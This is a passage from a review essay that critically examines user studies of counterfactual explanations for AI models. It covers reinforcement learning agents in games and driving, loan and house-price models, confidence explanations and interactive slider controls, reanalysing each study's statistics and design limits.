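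Understanding the strategies didn't help people choose between agents. For each pair, participants picked which agent they would want to play on their behalf if the goal was to score more points, and which if the goal was to survive longer. Neither explanation group did significantly better than the control group. Huber and colleagues point out that people also need to understand Pacman to answer these questions. Many assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can win by collecting the large rewards for eating blue ghosts. A participant could work out that an agent avoided ghosts and still misjudge how well it would score.

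Participants didn't like the explanations much. The control group, which saw no explanations, rated its satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5 after the strategy task, significantly higher than the 3.20 for the older method. Huber and colleagues had predicted that the newer method would raise satisfaction and tested for an increase, so they report only that it did not. But their *p*-value of .996 for an increase implies a *p*-value of about .004 for a decrease, so the newer method's group, which understood the agents best, was probably less satisfied than the control group. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the pictures, and comparing two screens also takes more effort than looking at one. The usual worry is the opposite, that people will like explanations without learning from them.

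### Predicting the next action

Two game states can look alike but be many moves apart. For example, a wall between an agent and its target may fill only one square of the screen, but the agent might need several moves to get around it. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore looks for counterfactuals that the agent could actually reach. It searches through sequences of actions from the current state and scores each sequence by how short it is, how likely the agent would be to take it, and how reliably it leads to a state where the agent does what the user asked about. The outcome of a sequence is uncertain because trees and walls in the game can grow back while the agent is moving.

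A user study compared reachable counterfactuals with ones from the method of Huber and colleagues, using a small game in which an agent has to shoot a dragon. The analysis included 121 of the 153 people recruited. For each of two agents, participants studied ten situations with counterfactuals, then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without them. They were right 76.2 percent of the time with the reachable counterfactuals and 70.9 percent with the others (*p* = .0185).

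Participants were also asked which agent they would choose to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. One agent walked around walls, while the other cut through them at a high cost. Participants chose correctly 53.2 percent of the time with reachable counterfactuals and 58.6 percent with the others, when guessing would give 50 percent. The difference between the two kinds of counterfactual was not significant. These results are surprisingly poor for a question that seems to need no special knowledge of the game, though the ten explained situations may not have shown enough of the agents' behavior around walls.

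The study compares one kind of counterfactual with another, so it can't show that either is better than no explanation. The rival method was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for images, and in this game it often produced impossible states or states in which the agent didn't take the promised action. A later paper by the same group cites the study as showing that counterfactuals improve understanding and support decision-making, which is more than the study found.

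Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, use "counterfactual" in a different sense. They move the agent to places it wouldn't normally visit and record what it does from there, rather than looking for a change that would reverse a decision. This answers a "what if" question, but it is closer to showing people a wider range of examples than to telling them that an income of 35 would have been enough.

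The agent had to cross a small building with four rooms. It had learned to reach its goal from the room where it trained, but usually failed when it started in another room. Each participant watched ten videos, then answered ten questions about how the agent would behave from new starting points. One group saw random videos from the training room, another saw moments when the agent was most certain what to do, and a third saw the agent start from places all over the building.

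| | Random moments | Most certain moments | New starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right video of the agent's behavior (guessing: 33%) | 4% | 15% | 36% |
| Predicted success or failure (guessing: 50%) | 63% | 64% | 69% |

The improvement on the first task is significant, but it took people only from far below chance to roughly chance. The first two groups had watched an agent that nearly always succeeded, which is probably why they chose a wrong answer showing an agent that always succeeded in the new room. The wider range of videos stopped people from making this mistake but didn't enable them to recognize the agent's actual behavior. Each group also had only ten people. On the second task, with 17 to 21 people per group, the differences were not significant.

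### Working out how to prevent a crash

An explanation that only shows a different situation leaves out how to reach it. After a car crash, it may be true that the car would have been safe in the left lane, but that is useless if another vehicle was blocking the lane. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) looks for a different sequence of past actions. For a simulated car on a highway, it takes the last five actions before a crash and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided the crash, such as slowing down two steps earlier. It prefers sequences that change few actions, change them late, and have a good chance of working even if the other cars behave differently.

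An explanation that names a replacement action is closer to recourse than the image explanations are, because it tells people what to do. Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 people online and showed each of them ten crashes with explanations. Every explanation said which action to change, but only one group also read what to replace it with. Participants then saw new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action responsible and say how to prevent the crash. Each test case had only one solution, and a display error left nine of the ten usable.

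The group that read the alternatives found the right action in 42.6 percent of cases, compared with 42.2 percent for the other group. If there were 30 people in each group, which fits the percentages, the difference is one answer out of 270. People who had read the alternatives came up with a successful correction in 17.0 percent of cases, compared with 18.5 percent for those who hadn't. Although the first group was no better at preventing crashes, its members rated their explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and said the explanations had made them more confident (*p* = .034).

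The comparison is carefully controlled, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even if everyone had been equally able, the results would be compatible with a true difference of 8 percentage points in either direction on finding the right action, which is larger than the 5-point advantage of reachable counterfactuals in the dragon game. Because both groups had explanations, we also can't tell whether the explanations taught people more than simply watching ten crashes would have.

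### Longer chains of events

Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that their explanations failed because the task was more complex than those in earlier studies. Those studies showed people one situation at a time, whereas someone trying to prevent a crash has to connect several actions, the movement of other cars and an outcome a few steps later. The results for the different tasks seem to fit this idea.

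| Task | Study | Counterfactual group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the faulty agent | Olson and colleagues | 90% | 47% (closest real screens) |
| Recognize a strategy | Huber and colleagues | 1.65 of 3 | 0.8 of 3 (no explanation) |
| Predict the next action | Gajcin and Dusparic, dragon game | 76% | 71% (other counterfactuals) |
| Choose an agent | Huber and colleagues | No significant difference | No explanation |
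| Choose an agent | Gajcin and Dusparic, dragon game | 53% | 59% (other counterfactuals) |
| Find the action behind a crash | Gajcin and Dusparic, highway | 43% | 42% (same action, no alternative) |
| Correct a crash | Gajcin and Dusparic, highway | 17% | 19% (same action, no alternative) |

But the comparison groups differ as much as the tasks do. The Pacman control group had no explanation, so counterfactuals had plenty of room to help. The comparison group in the highway study had most of the same information, so even a good explanation might have made only a small difference. If Gajcin and Dusparic had included a group without explanations, the results in the last two rows might have been closer to those in the second.

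Comparing tasks within a study is more informative, since the people, agents and explanations stay the same. In Pacman, the newer counterfactuals helped people recognize strategies but not choose between agents. In the dragon game, reachable counterfactuals were better than the others for predicting actions but not for choosing an agent. These results suggest that the benefits don't carry over easily to a harder question. But the choice tasks were short, with five scored comparisons in Pacman and two questions in the dragon game, so a benefit would have been harder to detect.

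These questions may be harder because the answer isn't visible in the explanation, rather than because the chain is longer. To choose a Pacman agent, people need to know how the game awards points, which they can't learn from a picture of a missing ghost. Counterfactuals may help when the explanation itself contains the answer. The ship that never moves is the fault, the ghost that disappears is the object that matters, and Alien Zoo players could enter the suggested diet as their next move. Much of the benefit may disappear once people have to combine what they saw with something else, such as the rules of the game or the position of other cars, even if this takes only one step.

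The highway data could help separate these explanations. In some crashes the decisive action came just before the collision, and in others it may have come several steps earlier. If long chains are the problem, people who read the alternatives should do better than the comparison group only on the first kind of crash. Nine test questions would give only a rough answer, but a new experiment could vary the number of steps and keep everything else the same.

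Most of the participants were also new to reinforcement learning. Frost and colleagues suspect that some of their online workers made misleading assumptions, for example that an agent that does well in one place will do well everywhere. They suggest testing developers, who have more time to get to know an agent, and Gajcin and Dusparic also want to test experts. A developer who already knows how the highway simulation works might learn much more from an alternative sequence of actions than a newcomer would.

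None of these experiments is more recent than 2024, and none used an agent built on a language model. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, have since applied four of the methods to a larger problem, a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme in which an agent decides how many bicycles to move between stations. They report only computed measures, and say that these don't show how useful the explanations are to users. Some of the measures are discouraging. The method of Huber and colleagues changed, on average, about 26 of the 38 features that describe each situation, and even the method that changed the fewest changed about 12. The best results with people came from much simpler explanations, pictures in which a participant had only to notice which of four objects never changed.

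## Experiments that change how the explanation is presented

The same counterfactual information can be presented in a sentence, a table or a picture, but experiments often change the amount of information along with the format. For example, a graph of how a lender treats different incomes shows many incomes, while a sentence usually mentions one, so people who do better with the graph may be learning from the extra numbers rather than the format. A third variable is which counterfactual people see, which Kuhl and colleagues changed in the Alien Zoo.

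### A point, several points or a range

The lender in the earlier examples approves an application if 2 × income − loan is at least 60. It gave the applicant with an income of 30 and a loan of 10 a point counterfactual, an income of 35 with the same loan. It could instead have given her a range counterfactual by saying that it would have approved any income from 36 to 45 with any loan from 5 to 12. To confirm this, we only need to check the lowest income with the largest loan, because every other combination in the range scores higher. That combination scores 2 × 36 − 12 = 60, just enough for approval.

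The point is much less helpful for judging other cases. Suppose the applicant could manage an income of 36 but needs a loan of 13. This is close to the point she was given, with a total difference of 1 + 3 = 4, but it scores 59 and the lender would refuse it. An income of 40 with a loan of 15 is farther away, with a total difference of 10, but it scores 65 and the lender would approve it. Someone who assumes that cases nearer the point are safer would wrongly judge the first case safer than the second.

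Ranges have drawbacks too. This one doesn't contain the point, because a range that allows loans up to 12 has to start at an income of 36. To allow loans up to 20, it would have to start at 40. Making a range wider on one feature means making it narrower on another. A range also gives no information about cases outside it. An income of 40 with a loan of 15 is outside this range, so a reader who takes the range for the lender's whole rule will wrongly expect a refusal.

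The lender could also give several points, such as an income of 35 with a loan of 10, 34 with 8, and 40 with 20, which all score 60. A careful reader could work out from these that an extra thousand of income makes up for an extra two thousand of loan, which the range doesn't show. But with a more complicated model, cases between the approved points might not be approved.

### Loan decisions explained with points and ranges

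The main comparison of points and ranges comes from VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*. They trained a model on a public set of loan applications, using the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. The 252 participants, recruited online, imagined that the model had refused them a loan. Each participant saw either points or ranges throughout, in one of three forms: a table of numbers, a sentence, or a set of number lines. The three forms had the same information and colors.

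Participants answered 12 questions, each about a different refused application with its own explanation. In four questions, they said which of two changes was more likely to lead to approval, or whether neither would. In another four, they predicted whether the model would approve a new application. In the last four, the model had approved a new application, and participants said which feature would be most likely to cause a refusal if it changed a little. They earned a bonus for accuracy.

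| | Ranges | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 12) | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Self-rated understanding (maximum 25) | 18.33 | 13.49 |
| Confident predictions (of 4) | 2.17 | 1.31 |

The difference in correct answers is about 1.8 standard deviations, several times larger than any difference between groups in the drink-driving studies. Participants who read ranges did better on all three kinds of question. They were also more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the model slightly more. A prediction counted as confident if the participant called approval or refusal "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely".

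Participants' descriptions of how they answered help explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 described judging by closeness. One looked for numbers that were "close enough" but had no way of knowing how close was enough. Of the 127 people who saw ranges, only 14 mentioned closeness, while 59 described checking whether the new values fell inside the range. Checking a range is easier and more reliable than judging closeness, but some of them assumed that an application matching most of the ranges would probably succeed, which the explanation did not guarantee.

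### Guessing, and questions that suit a range

A score of 5.46 out of 12 sounds like a modest understanding, but many of the questions had only a few possible answers. Someone who guessed would get a third of the first kind right, because there were three options. The approval questions used a four-point scale, but the model's decision can only be approval or refusal, so a guess would be right half the time. The last kind had four options. The expected score is therefore

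$$4\times\tfrac13+4\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14\approx 4.33$$

The point group answered only about one more question correctly than expected from guessing, and the range group about five more. The published standard error implies that the point group's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is about what guessing would produce. There is therefore little sign that some people had worked out how to use the points while others hadn't, though this doesn't mean that everyone was guessing.

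Without a no-explanation control, we can't tell whether the points helped at all. People who saw no explanation might have scored above 4.33 by using common sense about loans. They might also have scored below it, because VanNostrand and colleagues deliberately included some strange explanations, such as one in which the applicant had to earn less and borrow more. (They told participants to ignore their expectations, but 69 people still expressed confusion about why the model wanted these changes. One called the suggestions "illogical", and another thought the lender might be "predatory".)

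The questions also favored ranges. For the last four, the researchers changed an application to fit the explanation and then moved one value close to the end of its approved range. Only readers given ranges could see where that end was. In the first four questions, the options apparently did not always include the exact value shown in the point explanation, since one reader of these explanations reported choosing "the nearest values". It is therefore unsurprising that ranges did better, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how many questions required information that only the ranges gave.

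Even when an explanation gives a range, the decision may not change at the end of it. Suppose our applicant now has an income of 40 and a loan of 11. The loan is only 1 below its upper limit and the income is 4 above its lower limit, so someone reading the range would say the decision is more sensitive to the loan. But the lender would accept a loan of up to 20 with this income, and would refuse if her income fell below 35.5. The loan could rise by 9 while the income could fall by only 4.5, so she would worry about the wrong feature. Asking people about approved cases outside the range would show how many make this mistake.

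All the explanations stayed on screen while participants answered, so the experiment tests whether people can use a range, not whether they learned how the model worked. Participants who saw ranges got a new applicant and a new range for every question, and they could answer most questions by checking numbers against that range, without remembering earlier questions.

VanNostrand and colleagues also report that participants judged their own understanding reasonably well, because self-rated understanding and confidence both predicted the number of correct answers. But this analysis combined the two groups, and participants who saw ranges scored higher on all three measures. The measures would therefore be related even if participants couldn't tell how well they were doing relative to others in their group. Based on the published results, the difference between the groups could account for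 about half of the relationship.

### Ranges in a harder task

*Improving understanding and trust in AI*, by Tabea Röber and others, does include a control group. In early 2025, 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of a model. The data were synthetic but based on the Dutch housing market, and each house had ten features, including living area, garden size and year of construction. Participants saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or range counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 euros less.

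The researchers call this a within-subjects experiment in the abstract, but they randomly assigned each person to one of the four conditions for all 70 tasks. Each group therefore had only about 59 people, so differences between individuals could easily hide a small effect.

For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's price and the explanation, then estimated the true price. The table shows how much smaller each group's errors were than the control group's, in standard deviations, after adjusting for gender, education and age.

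| Explanation | Reduction in error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 0.10 | .163 |
| Point counterfactual | 0.12 | .079 |
| Range counterfactual | 0.16 | below .05 |

Only the range group did significantly better than the control group. But it did just 0.04 standard deviations better than the point group, and according to the paper, the differences between types of explanation were not significant. This doesn't fit the abstract's claim that the results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges over the other types tested. A significant improvement over the control group for ranges and a nonsignificant one for points are not enough to show that ranges are better than points.

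The advantage of ranges over the control group is also fairly uncertain. The results for the other two groups imply a standard error of about 0.07, which would put the *p*-value for ranges near .02. A simple correction for comparing three groups with the control would raise it above .05.

It is also unclear whether the task measured understanding. Participants could see the model's price while they were estimating the true one, so someone who knew nothing about houses could do well by copying it. Later in the experiment, Röber and colleagues found that people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the model. The range group may have made better estimates simply because it stayed closer to the model's price. The researchers could check this by measuring how far each estimate was from that price.

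The next 20 houses tested understanding better, because participants saw only each house's features and had to estimate both the true price and the price the model would predict. Afterwards they got feedback and, unless they were in the control group, an explanation. No group was significantly better than another at either task. So there is no clear sign that the range group had learned more about the model, whatever it gained while the model's price and explanation were visible.

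In the last 30 tasks, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or have the model do it. The range group chose the model significantly more often than the control group when all ten features were visible, but the point and feature-importance groups did not. When the researchers hid three of the features, no group differed significantly from the control group, and every group chose the model most of the time.

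The reported effect on reliance is strangely large. A coefficient of 3.989 means that the range group's odds of choosing the model were about 54 times those of comparable people in the control group. Estimates this large can arise when many people choose the same option nearly every time, so this one shouldn't be read as a typical change in behavior. The experiment also doesn't show that the extra reliance was well judged. Following the model was usually a good idea here, but the researchers did not vary its accuracy to see whether the range group would also follow it when it was wrong.

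This experiment gives much weaker support for ranges than the loan experiment. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the loan questions were about information in the range itself, while readers can't learn a house's true price from a range showing how to make it cheaper. Attention may also have mattered. Röber and colleagues paid £1.50 plus a chance to win a gift card for a session of about 25 minutes, and they acknowledge that online participants may have lacked motivation for such a demanding task.

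The two experiments also used different kinds of ranges. VanNostrand and colleagues' example explanation allows incomes from $412 to $1,013, where the corresponding point is $854. Röber and colleagues used ranges of a fixed size, each covering a tenth of the feature's full span. For our lender, this might mean an income from 36 to 38 with a loan from 8 to 12. That range is safe, but its upper limit of 38 comes from the size the researchers chose, not from anything the lender does. People may learn more from a wide range than from a narrow one, but neither experiment tested this.

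Röber and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lucic and others, which used ranges to explain why a sales forecasting model had made large errors. Participants averaged about 81 percent on the tasks, but the study had no control group, so it doesn't show how much the ranges helped.

### One counterfactual or several

Some methods produce several counterfactuals, so that people can choose a change that suits them. Seeing several could give people a better idea of what the system responds to, or it could give them too much to read. Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, a laboratory study with 112 participants and a loan scenario. People who saw several counterfactuals scored higher on satisfaction and on questions that tested their understanding than people who saw one.

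Clara Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), describes the interface in more detail. Each counterfactual had its own card in a grid, and the card listed only the features that would have to change. Users could search the cards or sort them by the number of changes.

The improvement in understanding is plausible, but it partly depends on the topics in Bove's questionnaire, which were the nature of counterfactual examples, their "if... then..." effects, and the fact that there can be several of them. People who had seen only one counterfactual would have had less information for answering questions about the last topic. Someone can also understand that an explanation shows possible changes and still be unable to predict what the model will do with a new applicant. The result is therefore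 good evidence that seeing several counterfactuals didn't overwhelm people, but weaker evidence that it helped them learn how the model worked.

Bove and her colleagues also tried to make the cards easier to compare. The enhanced version crossed out the applicant's original values, printed the new ones in green, and had buttons for filtering the cards, for example to show only the most varied. Each card also showed how feasible its changes were, using a domain expert's ratings of each possible change as easy, moderate or difficult. A card with several changes took the rating of the hardest one. Because these ratings came from the expert and not from the model, the enhanced version changed the content of the explanation as well as its form.

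There is little evidence that these additions helped. According to the conference paper's abstract, participants' written answers gave encouraging signs that the additions improved understanding, while the thesis abstract describes the additions as promising for satisfaction. Both abstracts report a clear statistical benefit from showing several counterfactuals instead of one, but neither reports such a benefit from these additions. To separate the effect of the layout from that of the feasibility ratings, the researchers would have to show some participants the ratings without the new layout.

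VanNostrand and colleagues expected ranges to work better than single points because of Bove's finding, since a range contains many counterfactual points. But no experiment here compares a range with several points. Several points can reveal a trade-off between income and loan, while a range shows which combinations are safe. An experiment could easily give one group a range and another group the corners of that range as separate examples, then ask both about cases inside it, outside it and on the line between approval and refusal.

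### Sentences, tables and pictures

The loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues is the clearest test of form, because the sentence, the table and the number lines contained the same information. They found no effect of form on the number of correct answers (*p* = .746). They also calculated a Bayes factor of 22 in favor of no effect, which means the results were about 22 times as probable if form made no difference as they were if it did.

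The Bayes factor of 22 depends on how large an effect the researchers expected if there was one, so it doesn't prove in general that form doesn't matter. But the published results also imply that any difference between two forms was probably smaller than one question out of 12, compared with a gap of 3.8 questions between ranges and points. For self-rated understanding, the evidence for no effect was weaker, with a Bayes factor of 5.

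Form did affect how long people took. Those who saw number lines spent an average of 6.0 minutes on the 12 questions, compared with 7.0 minutes for tables and 8.2 for sentences. The difference between number lines and sentences is significant (*p* = .004) and comes to about 11 seconds per question. VanNostrand and colleagues think people had to reread the sentences to find the numbers they needed. An extra 11 seconds hardly matters to someone who is seriously trying to get a loan, but it might matter to someone who gives up on an explanation after a glance. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the participants had a financial reason not to give up.

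Form also changed how ranges affected confidence. With sentences and tables, readers shown ranges made significantly more confident predictions than readers shown points, but with number lines they did not (*p* = .92). One possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that a number line makes it easy to see that a new value is close to the suggested one, so readers shown points feel safer relying on closeness. If so, number lines would be making people more confident in a method that doesn't work well.

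The three forms were also quite similar. All appeared in the same interface, highlighted the same changes in red and blue, and listed the features separately. VanNostrand and colleagues did this so that only the form would differ, but they note that they can't be sure any of the designs was the best of its kind. They cite a study by Szymanski and others that compared various kinds of explanation for predicted reading times and found that people understood best with text and pictures together. None of these counterfactual experiments tried that combination.

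Röber and colleagues also assigned people at random to sentences, tables or pictures, but the paper's main text gives no separate results for the three forms. It reports only that ranges still beat the control group when the analysis took form into account, which neither supports nor contradicts the loan experiment. With four types of explanation and three forms, each combination would have had only about 20 people, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

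A team at the University of Melbourne compared tables with graphs in two studies, first reported by Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*. Their counterfactuals explained how sure a model was of its prediction, not the prediction itself. If $P$ is the probability that the model gives to one of two answers, its confidence is

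$$U=|2P-1|$$

so a probability of 0.75 gives a confidence of 0.5. For example, the model might predict with 57.8 percent confidence that a man in a service job earns less than $50,000. The table shows that its confidence would fall to 42.1 percent if he were a skilled specialist and to 30.1 percent if he were a manager, although it would still make the same prediction. The graph shows how the confidence changes across the values of one feature.

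One study was about income and the other about whether employees would leave a company. Each had 90 participants, of whom 30 saw explanations as tables, 30 saw them as graphs and 30 saw no explanation. Participants answered ten questions about which of three people would get the model's most confident prediction. They gained one point for each right answer, lost two for each wrong one and got zero for saying they didn't have enough information.

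Both explanation groups scored significantly higher than the control group in both studies. This is not surprising, because the explanations were on screen and sometimes contained the answer. A participant asked to compare a manager, a skilled specialist and a service worker could find the confidence for all three occupations in the explanation, while the control group had to rely on intuition. The scoring probably widened the gap too, because a control participant who guessed every time would average −10, while one who always said they didn't have enough information would score 0.

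Graphs and tables did not differ significantly in either study (*p* = .13 for income and .86 for employees). With only 30 people per group, though, the income study could have missed a substantial advantage for graphs. The two formats also conveyed different information. A graph could show a feature's whole range of values but varied only that feature, while a table gave two alternatives to the original case and could change several features at once.

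In the income study, people who saw graphs were also more satisfied and trusted the model more than people who saw tables. In the employee study, neither difference was significant. The positive results are less certain than reported. For trust, the effect sizes and *p*-values seem consistent only if the analysis treated each participant's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people. For example, the reported advantage of tables over no explanation in the income study (*r* = .21) has a *p*-value below .001, but an effect of that size with 30 people per group would have a *p*-value of about .16. The tests of understanding don't have this problem.

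In a later analysis, *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) classified 1,112 written comments from the same two studies to examine why people chose their answers. The table combines the studies and shows some of the reasons behind wrong answers and "not enough information" answers.

| Reason | Tables | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the value nearest to an example and missed the trend | 8 | 0 |
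| Thought the explained person was too different from those in the question | 21 | 0 |
| Would not go beyond the values shown | 3 | 15 |
| Assumed a trend across categories | 39 | 21 |
| Read a trend backwards | 27 | 23 |

People who gave the first two reasons treated the table as a set of examples. In one question, the employees had daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247, and the model was more confident that people would leave if their pay was lower. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, the rate with the highest confidence in the table. Many point readers in the loan experiment also reasoned from closeness. Nobody who saw a graph gave either reason, probably because a line makes the trend obvious.

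The problem with graphs was that people were unwilling to assume that the line would continue beyond its ends. The model in these studies was simple enough that the trend did continue in the same direction, but participants had no way of knowing that, and their caution would be sensible with many other models. Le and colleagues recommend including all the relevant values in the explanation instead of expecting people to extend the trend.

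Only participants in the employee study assumed a trend across categories. Most of the explanations in that study showed categories as numbers, while those in the income study named them in words. The model was most confident that an employee would stay at job level 2, but some participants assumed that its confidence would keep rising with the job level. Graphs made this mistake less common but didn't prevent it.

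## Experiments on the effort and control asked of users

In most of the experiments so far, people read whichever counterfactual the software gave them. Some interfaces involve them more, for example by letting them forbid changes to a feature or say which changes they would find hardest. This could help them learn how the system works, or it could distract them.

Suppose the lender's website lets the applicant with an income of 30 and a loan of 10 lock a feature. If she locks the loan, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 35. If she locks her income, it is a loan of 0. From the two counterfactuals together, but not from either alone, she can work out that 5 thousand more income counts as much as 10 thousand less borrowing.

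Suppose the website has sliders that set how much each kind of change counts. At the normal settings, the suggestion is to earn 5 more. Once changes to income count more than twice as much as changes to the loan, the suggestion changes to borrowing 10 less. A user who understands the sliders could learn the same trade-off from the point where the suggestion changes. Other users will see the advice change for no apparent reason and end up studying the sliders instead of the lender.

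*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether people understand a model better when they can adjust its explanations. Educational research suggests that people learn by testing their own ideas. In 2019, Cheng and others found that explanations with sliders improved tested and self-rated understanding of a model that judged student applications, although people took longer. Other studies found that interactive explanations made people more satisfied without improving their understanding. Many of these comparisons were unfair, because people who could adjust the explanation could get more information about the model than people who couldn't.

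### When an explanation is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat attention to an explanation as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. A person can accept the system's answer, which takes no effort, or engage with the task by solving it herself or checking the answer. An explanation should make her more likely to engage if it makes checking much easier, but she may as well ignore it if checking it is as much work as doing the task.

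The researchers tested this by asking participants which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

In an experiment with 340 people, the highlighted path did not clearly change overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, which are hard to solve unaided. Another 170 people got the path in words ("left, up, right, up"). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who had no explanation. Another explanation colored everything after the illegal step blue, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion in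 any maze.

In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the researchers' statistical model, though, showing the path had more than twice the effect of the larger bonus. This is encouraging for designers, who can make an explanation easier to check but usually can't pay people to read it.

In an experiment with 200 people, Butz and others found the opposite pattern for difficulty. Feature-based explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy, and the effect disappeared as decisions got harder. The two results can be reconciled, though only with an explanation made after the fact. Anyone can see a path cross a wall, however large the maze, but a person who finds a decision hard may also find it hard to tell whether the system has weighted each feature correctly. Almost any result would fit the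 cost-benefit account if researchers could decide afterwards how much effort the checking had taken, so they need to measure that effort separately.

The maze experiments used no counterfactuals and didn't test whether people understood the AI. Their explanations also showed whether the answer was right, which a counterfactual usually can't do. "With an income of 35, we would have approved the loan" may be true whether or not the refusal was a mistake. Still, the account gives us a reason to expect people to skim a demanding explanation if they earn the same fee whatever they learn. It is less useful for predicting what happens when they do make an effort, because they may focus on the wrong thing.

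### Who sets the sliders

Kölmel and colleagues tested this with 64 students at a laboratory in Karlsruhe. The participants studied a model that sorted cases into two classes using five features, labeled only A to E. Only A, B and C affected the classification. Participants had 30 minutes to explore ten cases. They could request counterfactuals as often as they liked, and each request returned ten.

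The software weighted each feature when it searched for the nearest counterfactual. In the fixed group, every feature had the same weight. In the randomized group, the software chose new weights for every request and sometimes excluded a feature. In the user-controlled group, participants set the weights and exclusions themselves. Kölmel and colleagues expected the randomized group to learn the most, because it would see varied counterfactuals without having to adjust any settings.

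| | Fixed | Randomized | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases opened plus requests made) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

The user-controlled group explored about twice as much as the fixed group, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or on the test of objective understanding. The user-controlled group rated its own understanding significantly lower than the fixed group.

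The last two rows come from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding people find a task. Judging by the averages, Kölmel and colleagues appear to have used a scale of about 20 points. The user-controlled group reported more frustration than the fixed group, by over one standard deviation, and higher mental demand, by about one and a half standard deviations.

The randomized group had no sliders to operate, but mental demand was significantly higher there than in the fixed group, and about halfway between the levels in the other two groups. Varied counterfactuals therefore seem to be tiring even without sliders. Frustration was lowest in the randomized group, so it probably came from operating the controls and not from the counterfactuals they produced.

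These controls may have been particularly confusing. According to one passage in the paper, lowering a slider made the software more likely to change that feature, except that the lowest setting locked the feature completely. Another passage implies that the sliders worked the other way around, which would make more sense. If participants used the version described in the first passage, their frustration is unsurprising, and the experiment would provide little evidence about better-designed controls.

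### Why more exploring didn't help

With 21 or 22 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. But the published averages and standard deviations imply that user control, compared with fixed settings, changed the test score by between a 1.2-point drop and a 0.6-point gain. A 0.6-point gain is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is smaller than the advantage of counterfactuals over no explanation in the first drink-driving study, so the results are evidence against a large benefit from control.

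High scores in every group could also have hidden a benefit. Users predicted the model's answer three times, then answered two questions about which change would reverse an answer and one about which features mattered. The fixed group averaged 2.45 out of 3 on what appear to be the predictions, which left little room for improvement. (The published table lists this average under the part with only two questions, so two labels seem to be swapped.) But the average for the question about features was 3.86, apparently out of 5, which left more room.

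The user-controlled group had the lowest average on that question, 3.52, though the difference wasn't significant. The question should have favored this group, because a participant could lock A, B and C and ask for counterfactuals that changed only D and E. The software would probably find none and display an error message, which would be strong evidence that D and E didn't matter. Participants in this group excluded features about a third of the time, and Kölmel and colleagues think they were trying to make the task simpler. People who exclude features to have fewer columns to look at may see an error message as a nuisance rather than as evidence. The researchers logged what each person did, so they could check whether participants who systematically locked features scored higher.

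The fixed group may also have had all the information it needed. Judging by its exploration figures, each person made very roughly 30 requests, which would have produced about 300 counterfactuals, whereas participants in the drink-driving study read only 40 explanations. The other groups made perhaps 70 or more requests per person, but with only five features to learn about, the extra examples may have added nothing. Control might be more useful to someone who has time for only three or four requests. Kölmel and colleagues also suggest that their task was too simple for control to matter.

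The study had no control group without explanations, so it can't show directly that the counterfactuals taught people anything. Guessing is a reasonable substitute for that group, because the features had no names and the model put all ten cases in the same class, so people without counterfactuals would have had almost nothing to learn from. If each of the five features counted for one point, guessing would give about 4.7 out of 10. All three groups scored nearly 3 points more than that. Other users might not learn as much, because the participants were studying technical subjects, about half of them computer science, and the researchers had excluded six people who failed questions about the instructions.

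Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group rated its own understanding higher because of an illusion of explanatory depth, a tendency to overestimate how well we understand complicated things. But the fixed group did as well on the test as the others and rated itself close to the middle of the scale, so it is equally fair to say that the user-controlled group underestimated itself. Participants rated the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works", and those who had spent half an hour with puzzling sliders might reasonably have taken "algorithm" to include the sliders.

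### User feedback or a better search

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, the adaptation of the Alien Zoo by Suffian, Kuhl and others, compared two programs that used feedback from users. Everyone who got counterfactuals in that study gave the same kind of feedback. Kölmel and colleagues cite the study, which seems to disagree with theirs, and wrongly describe it as showing that counterfactuals work better with user feedback than without it.

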